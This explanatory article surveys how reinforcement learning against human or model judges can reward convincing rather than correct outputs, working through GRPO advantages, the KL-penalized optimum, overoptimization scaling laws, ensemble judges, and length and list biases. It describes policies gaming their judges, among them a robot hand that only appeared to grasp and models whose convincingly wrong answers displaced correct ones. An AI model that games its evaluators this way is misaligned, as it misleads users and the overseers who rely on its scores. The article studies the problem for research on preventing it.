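# How training against human or model judges can select convincing rather than correct outputs

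## Judges, exact checks and the gap between approval and correctness

In the later stages of training, developers shape a language model largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a judge, a person or another model that assesses how good an output is. Judges accept some wrong answers because those answers look right, so training on a judge's approval rewards them too.

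*Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early case involving a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. People compared short clips of its behaviour and picked the better one. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Raters had trouble judging depth from the video, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as a visual aid, which fixed this particular problem. The post doesn't report how often the behaviour appeared, so the case is more an anecdote than an experiment, but it illustrates the whole mechanism. Hand positions that raters approved of earned reward and so became more frequent, without the robot needing any notion of a rater or of deceiving one.

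### From a score to a trained model

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, and training changes those probabilities. In a simplified round of training, the policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the training reward. The algorithm then makes the outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

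*Olmo 3* (2025) trains an openly documented language model with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each output relative to others from the same prompt. In the Olmo version, an output's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and three get a reward of 1 while five get 0. The average is 0.375, so each of the three has an advantage of +0.625 and each of the five has −0.375. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Correctness affects the advantage only through the reward, so a wrong answer that gets a 1 is reinforced just as strongly as a right one.

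Human scores are too slow for this loop, which can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around the problem by training a second network, a reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. A rater saw two clips of one to two seconds each and chose one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The average choice took three to five seconds. The researchers then adjusted the reward model until its scores, r, fitted the recorded choices under this formula:

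$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The policy trains on the predicted scores, raters compare clips of its new behaviour, and their choices update the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

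The reward model has to be updated with new comparisons as the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start, the reward model captured part of the goal and the policy optimized that part. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys.

With language models, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Written answers to a prompt replace the clips, and the reward model assigns a number to each pair of prompt and answer.

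### Four sources of reward

Developers now choose among four broad sources for the score, one of which is a reward model. The sources differ in how much of the truth about an output is available to them.

An exact check uses fixed rules to decide whether an output passes. For maths, the Olmo 3 developers put the model's final answer into a standard form and compare it with the known answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, they run a set of tests. For instructions such as a length limit, they use small functions to test each constraint. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes rule-based validation as resistant to manipulation.

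That confidence extends only to what the rule checks. A check on the final answer doesn't examine the reasoning, so a lucky guess passes. Tests cover only the inputs their writer thought to include, and the writer is sometimes a model. For several of its coding datasets, the Olmo team had models write the tests and ran them against model-written solutions. It kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. The remaining tests are applied exactly, but they are still a guess about what the task requires. A rule also gives no reward for qualities it doesn't check. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained purely on rule-based rewards, tended to mix languages in its answers. For the successor, DeepSeek kept the rule-based stage but followed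 it with supervised and preference-based training to fix the language mixing.

Exact checks also reject correct answers that use unexpected wording. One way to address this is to give a language model the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and have it judge whether the two answers agree. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a small Llama model replies "YES" or "NO". The researchers withhold the policy's reasoning from the judge to avoid biasing it, and re-grade some of the outputs with two judges from other model families in case the main one has systematic errors. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar rationale for grading against a reference, which needs no strict format and avoids the false rejections that rules produce. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but it must compare the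 answers correctly, and the reference must be right.

Many tasks have no reference answer, so developers use a model judge with a rubric or general instructions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints a prompt that uses general instructions. The judge receives only the user's request and the policy's output, and returns a whole number from 0 to 9. The prompt ranks faithful execution of the request ahead of helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It also instructs the judge to treat any output "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" as very poor, which can help only if the judge recognises such outputs.

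A rubric lists weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and the judge marks each as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula, which adds the weights of the good features the judge finds and the bad features it finds absent, then divides by the total of all weights, ignoring minus signs. Take an invented medical rubric with 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the combination earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge reads a vague phrase about dosing as a stated dose, the same answer earns 1.0. People can inspect the criteria, which is an advantage over a bare number. But a flaw that no criterion mentions does not lower the score, and for each criterion the judge must know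 or work out whether the claim is true. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the drawback of rubrics as a strong dependency on the quality of the model that applies them.

The remaining source is the human rater, or the reward model that stands in for one. The limits of access are easiest to see here, because the 2017 robotics researchers told raters to judge only events they saw in the clip. An appendix in the longer version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reproduces these instructions. The standard versions of the robot tasks also penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters can't see torque in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty from their measure of success. That was sensible for their experiment, but a developer who cares about a quantity that raters can't see doesn't have that option.

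A rater can see all of a long proof or an unfamiliar program, but may take hours to establish whether it is right. A reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgments, and it adds errors of its own when the policy writes things unlike anything the raters compared. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls a learned reward model an approximation whose flaws the policy can find, and advises readers to make a task checkable by program if at all possible.

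In practice developers combine these sources. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, about a fifth are general chat, scored by a model judge, and exact checks score the rest. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions, gives a rubric judge nine times the weight of a rule-based check. It describes the check as an anchor against reward hacking, the practice of raising the training reward without raising real quality. The type of judge has been changing too. DeepSeek used a trained reward model for free-form answers in 2024. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced conventional reward models with rubrics applied by the model being trained, which learns to answer and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this scoring is highly robust, but a model that misses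 an error while writing may miss the same error while grading.

### Approval and correctness as separate quantities

Identifying a judge's errors requires a standard independent of the judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often lump together as "reward". True reward is the score an output would get if it were judged only on what the developer wants, here mostly correctness. Human approval is the verdict of people, who usually work alone and under time pressure. Training reward is the number used to update the policy, and under RLHF it is typically a reward model's prediction of human approval.

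True reward is hard to obtain because establishing it usually takes several experts without a time limit, which is too expensive to do for every output in training. When an open-ended task has no agreed answer, researchers instead use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or panel used to evaluate the policy but never to train it. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth.

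With a standard in hand, two simple rates describe a judge's behaviour. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as correct. Here are invented figures for 100 answers, before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 10 | 10 |
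| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 30 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60 / 100 = 60% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 20 / 50 = 40% | 35 / 50 = 70% |

A developer who watches only the approval rate sees a gain of 15 points, all of which comes from wrong answers. In general:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false positive rate)

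Approval can rise because the policy is right more often, because it presents its right answers more clearly, or because its wrong answers have become more convincing. The second case is harmless, so rising approval with flat accuracy does not by itself prove that anyone is being misled.

The false positive rate can also rise without any answer becoming more persuasive. In the "before" column, the judge rejected 30 wrong answers. If training corrects 20 of those and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 70%. The judge still accepts 20 wrong answers, but only 30 wrong answers remain, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 67%. Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

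Papers also define false positive figures differently. Mahmoud and colleagues list a figure of 19.8% for GPT-4o-mini as a judge of science answers. This is a share of all judgments, because it adds up to 100% with the judge's false negatives and its agreement with the panel. The share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly credits must therefore be higher. Calculated as a share of all judgments, the 40% false positive rate in the "before" column above would be 20%.

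Training can move the policy from the left column to the right one by rewarding wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the policy can't yet solve a question, and all eight of its sampled answers are wrong. An exact check that works as intended gives all eight a zero, so the group has no effect on the policy. If a judge wrongly accepts two of them, the average reward is 0.25, which gives those two an advantage of +0.75 and the other six −0.25. Since all eight are wrong, the update can't favor correctness. It makes whatever led the judge to accept those two more likely, such as a confident tone or an error in a place the judge did not look.

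Training against a judge can also favour correct answers. The judge in the table accepts 80% of right answers and at first only 40% of wrong ones, so wherever the policy can produce both, right answers score higher on average. Whether training favours correct answers or merely convincing ones is an empirical question, and the outcome presumably depends on the judge, the difficulty of the questions and the length of training. Wen and colleagues reported that people's approval rose while correctness barely moved, but others have seriously challenged that finding. It is still unclear when training raises approval of wrong answers, and whether this is a different failure from a policy passing a leaky test, an automatic check that can be passed without doing the task and that involves no assessor to convince.

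## How optimization favours the answers a judge wrongly accepts

When developers train a policy on a judge's approval, accuracy can rise for a while and then fall, even though the approval rate climbs throughout. A judge that sorts most answers correctly can still produce this pattern if it scores a small share of wrong answers higher than right ones, because training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well.

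### Where KL-penalized training leads

A policy trained on reward alone may exploit the errors of its reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason why RLHF typically includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the answers that the new policy writes, find the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and average the results. If nothing has changed, the distance is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then tries to maximize

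average reward − β × KL distance

where β is a positive number that the developer sets. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it chase reward.

For a given prompt x, one policy maximizes this quantity exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here y is a possible answer, π₀ is its probability before training, π* is its probability at the optimum, and r is its reward. The function exp raises e ≈ 2.718 to the power in brackets. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π₀ × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β).

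*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the training objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL distance is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximises the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a belief update, with the old policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. If the reward is a judge's approval, the policy updates on evidence of approval rather than of correctness.

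Comparing two answers makes the effect easier to see. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, divides the formula for one output by the formula for another, so that Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

A small difference in reward can greatly change the odds between two answers. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer A a reward 0.2 higher than it gives a right answer B. At β = 0.1, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. At β = 0.05, they grow by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55.

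### Why accuracy rises and then falls

In an invented example, 20% of a policy's answers are correct at the start, 75% are plainly wrong and 5% are convincingly wrong. The judge accepts these with probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0, so the average reward for each type equals its acceptance probability.

For β = 0.25, the calculation runs as follows. Correct answers get a weight of 0.20 × exp(0.7/0.25) = 3.29, plainly wrong ones 0.75 × exp(0.2/0.25) = 1.67, and convincingly wrong ones 0.05 × exp(0.9/0.25) = 1.83. The weights add up to 6.79, which is Z. Dividing 3.29 by 6.79 gives an accuracy of 48%. The same steps for other values of β give this table, with rounded figures:

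| β | Correct (accuracy) | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approval rate | False positive rate | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 75% | 5% | 34% | 24% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 48% | 25% | 27% | 63% | 57% | 0.61 |
| 0.193 | 50% | 14% | 35% | 70% | 70% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 1% | 64% | 82% | 89% | 1.80 |
| 0.05 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 2.65 |

At first, the model gains reward mostly by writing fewer plainly wrong answers. Correct and convincingly wrong answers both become more common, and accuracy more than doubles. Once the plainly wrong answers are nearly gone, further optimization replaces correct answers with convincingly wrong ones, because those score 0.2 higher.

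As β falls, a type of answer gains share while its reward is above the policy's current average and loses share when it is below. Correct answers earn 0.7, so accuracy peaks when the approval rate reaches 70%, at β ≈ 0.193. There, the judge accepts the policy's wrong answers exactly as often as its right ones. GRPO pushes in the same direction, because a correct answer's expected advantage turns negative once the group average passes 0.7.

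As with the grasping robot, this can happen without any intent to deceive. The convincing wrong answers could be mistakes that became more common during training because the judge scored them highly.

A judge that prefers certain errors can reverse the gain in accuracy, but one that simply can't tell correct answers from convincingly wrong ones only limits it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at the optimum. If the judge accepted convincingly wrong answers with the same probability as correct ones, 0.7, their ratio would stay at 20 correct to 5 convincingly wrong, and accuracy would approach 80% without falling again. The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares what it learns across prompts. The paper's subtitle states that this sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

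The starting share of convincing errors matters too. If they make up 0.5% of the answers instead of 5%, with the difference added to the plainly wrong ones, accuracy at β = 0.1 is 83% rather than 35%. This mostly delays the drop, because accuracy falls to 42% at β = 0.05. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar dependence from training runs with deliberately flawed verifiers. When a verifier wrongly rewarded a certain behaviour, the effect depended mainly on how often the policy showed that behaviour at the start and how well the behaviour matched the true reward. In another test, the verifier accepted numerical answers within some range of the correct value, and the false positive rate rose close to 100%. Moving the accepted range entirely to one side of the correct value made the results even worse. The verifier's average error rate before training predicted these results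 poorly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the problem of predicting which flaws a policy will exploit.

Even with a fairly good judge, a larger share of accepted answers is wrong when the questions are harder. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, about 83% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) tests this on mathematical reasoning by having human experts re-check accepted answers. The share of false positives was larger among answers the model had needed more attempts to get accepted. Model judges that re-checked the same answers underestimated how many were false positives.

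### The over-optimization curves

Before any of these studies, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The small model's score served as the training reward, and the gold model's score stood in for the true reward.

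They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is selected, without further training. This gives a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Most of these runs had no KL penalty.

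In both cases the gold score rose and then declined while the training reward kept growing. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and his co-authors fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant a sets the strength of the early gains, and b sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce them. (The original uses α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty weight.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be accurate near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

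Larger reward models delay the decline. The constant b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of the constant a fitted all sizes, so a smaller b means a later and higher peak. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so this last result is tentative.

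Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization then makes answers longer than is useful. Random noise in the reward model would not explain the decline. If the training reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain would be noise, but the true reward would still rise with the training reward. Gao and colleagues also judged their policies too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, so the over-optimization they observed is good evidence that it doesn't depend on intent.

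The experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. If convincing answers fool the people who write the labels, the labels will also differ from the truth, and a gold model can't detect that difference. The paper acknowledges this limit and cites the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed this rise and fall in true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with openly available models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) did so with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the pattern to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to stand in for true reward.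 The reinforcement learning curve fitted well there too, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

The largest correction concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL distance allowed and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a typical prompt, then

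$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Up to a point, moving further from the starting policy makes larger gains possible. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), the comparisons can't support larger gains, and more optimization risks exploiting errors. The distance the policy is allowed to move should therefore grow only logarithmically with the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the predicted square root of log M. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but the square root fitted better for the larger models. The team also applied the KL-penalized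 formula by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and found the same growth. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, and name both as next steps.

If developers retrain the reward model k times during training, the reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k, assuming that a and b stay the same. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. This fits the survey's report that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but brings diminishing gains.

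### How far a KL penalty helps

In the worked example, strengthening the penalty from β = 0.05 to β = 0.25 raises accuracy from 7% to 48%, but a quarter of the answers are still plainly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the general trade-off. A strong penalty limits the policy to roughly what the reference policy can do, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward's errors. If the reference policy is poor, there may be no good setting in between.

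The deeper problem, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes, is that the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. Because it depends only on the old and new probabilities, the penalty is the same for a shift from wrong answers to right ones as for an equally large shift the other way.

Experiments give mixed results on how much the penalty helps. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The penalty made the policy settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given KL distance, though they caution that this could depend on their training setup. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a similar result for a model judge, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all leading to similar reward hacking. By contrast, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that policies trained on an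 ordinary reward model do much better with a KL penalty than without one. Its pessimistic reward model, which avoids overrating unfamiliar answers, did not need the penalty. These findings are compatible, because a penalty that acts like early stopping improves the final policy whenever training would otherwise run past the peak, but doesn't raise the peak.

Some evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the training procedure as well as on the optimum it targets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, in which developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. According to the formula for the optimum, each reset multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so k rounds should give the same result as one round with a penalty of β/k. In the experiments, the training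 reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula can't account for that difference, so it is better read as a description of the direction of optimization than as a forecast of a particular training run.

#### Rare answers with extreme scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty could fail completely. Their answer depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

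Suppose, for illustration, that a worthless output scores 1,000 and the old policy writes it once in a billion answers. A new policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 10 points of average reward at a KL distance of about 0.15 nats. If a rarer output scores a million and has an old probability of 10⁻¹⁸, writing it once in 10,000 answers adds 100 points at a KL distance of about 0.003 nats. With a light tail, probabilities fall too quickly as scores rise for this to work. If the output that scores 1,000 had an old probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, writing it 1% of the time would require a KL distance of about 10 nats.

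Kwa and colleagues prove the general version, that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy in KL distance. If the extreme scores come from errors, such a policy may be no better than the original. They name this outcome after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. But they also prove that if true quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty increases true quality without limit.

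The researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of sampled texts and searching for short texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Using the best text from the search 1% of the time would have moved the policy by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rare extremes. As a theoretical safeguard, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with the related Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores and rules out unlimited reward inflation for a broad class of tails.

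For the judges in this field, though, independence is probably the more important condition. A judge that returns a probability of acceptance can't give a score above 1, so the catastrophic case can't occur. Accuracy in the worked example still fell from 50% to 7% because the judge's error depends on correctness. By definition, only a wrong answer can be a false positive. Because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

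### Why ensembles keep the errors their members share

Another proposed safeguard is to combine several judges or reward models (an ensemble) in the hope that their errors differ. If three judges all behave like the one in the worked example, using their average or lowest score as the reward changes nothing, and accuracy at β = 0.1 remains 35%. Suppose one of them is replaced with a judge that accepts convincing wrong answers with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. Averaging then lowers the reward for these answers to 0.7, the same as for correct ones, and accuracy rises to 78%. Using the lowest score raises it to 97%. Taking the lowest score works here as long as at least one judge usually rejects the convincing wrong answers.

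Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining scores from five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They used the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest-score and penalty rules both eliminated over-optimization. Final performance improved by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to over-optimization when labels were noisy.

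Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. So combining the rules with a KL penalty works better than using either alone. Ensembles also needn't take much compute, since *Scalable Ensembling* reports a clear benefit over ordinary PPO from one reward model with three separate scoring heads.

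Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They compared reward models that differed only in their final training on preferences with models that were also pretrained separately, pretraining being the long initial phase of learning from general text. Separate pretraining produced more varied errors and better ensembles. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

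Even the better ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all members made. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data for a helpful assistant were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and contained more text copied from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and omitted numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A penalty for disagreement does not catch such shared errors because, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain, ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data.

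The two studies' results probably differ partly because they measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label their reward models' training data and to evaluate the results. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and added a second evaluator, PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the model trained on that data. An evaluator that shares the ensemble's training data may also share its errors, and so miss the reward hacking that exploits them.

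Recent work supports the more cautious view. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) formalises the limitation that disagreement among judges gives information about their individual errors but not about an error they all share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this in training, using the average of four language models' assessments of each solution as the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with known answers, accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, but here correctness was measured directly. The ensemble used plain averaging, so the result doesn't show how a stricter rule would have performed.

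A stricter rule that requires every judge to accept an answer does not look sufficient either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests three model judges, from two model families, on wrong computer programs. Individually, the judges accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the programs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept about 7%, but all three accepted 16.4%. In another test, an ensemble of judges from three model families used the lowest score any of them gave, and still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the best run and 65% on average.

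Errors that judges share can also lead a model to withhold correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a judge's mistakes carry over to the trained model when those mistakes are systematic. If the judge doubts a certain kind of correct answer, the model learns to refuse questions of that kind even when it could answer them correctly. Using several judges doesn't prevent this if they all share the same doubt.

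## What training on people's approval rewards besides correctness

Training makes a policy write more of whatever earns approval, which depends on who is judging and why. Developers pay annotators to assess the quality of answers, often to other people's questions. Annotators work quickly, so they have reason to judge by features they can see at a glance, such as length, layout and tone. Users who rate replies in their own conversations know better what they wanted, but their opinions and feelings are at stake, so they may reward a reply for taking their side. The audience of a sales pitch or a political argument decides whether to buy, vote or change their minds, rather than assessing quality. The persuader is rewarded for winning that decision, so accuracy counts only as far as it helps persuade them.

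To show that training amplifies a feature people like, a study has to compare outputs before and after training, or at least compare a reward model's preferences with those of the people it imitates. Showing that people like the feature isn't enough. Several well-known studies give much stronger evidence of the preference than of the amplification.

### Length and lists

The most direct evidence of amplification concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three preference datasets. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or word fragments) on WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on a set of dialogues. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length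 bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Improvement within bins accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on Stack Exchange. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. The 2% figure is less reliable because answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped on WebGPT, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger KL penalty.

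Singhal and his co-authors then replaced the reward model with a score that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Policies trained on this score beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on the dialogues. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human annotators, and they may favour length themselves. But length can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and his co-authors suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions.

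Only the WebGPT labels come from human annotators. The Stack Exchange preferences are based on upvotes and the dialogue preferences are synthetic, so the experiment is better evidence about reward models than about paid raters.

The more recent *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features separately: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments per pair. Four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges also chose between such pairs, and their choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred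 was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

Lists are an exception. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had structure. In the controlled pairs, the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The higher figure probably reflects the fact that little except structure differed between the two versions, rather than amplification by the models, because people judging the same pairs favoured structure about as often and disagreed with the models on only about 15% of pairs. Jargon is a clearer case of amplification. Annotators had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time in the training data, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the controlled jargon pairs, and the same was true of vagueness.

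Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy. For lists, the ensemble experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues show the result of training one. Roughly half of the trained policy's answers were lists, far more than in the preference data. So a policy can overproduce lists even when the reward model correctly predicts that people like them. A person comparing two answers may well prefer the one with bullet points without wanting half of all answers to have them.

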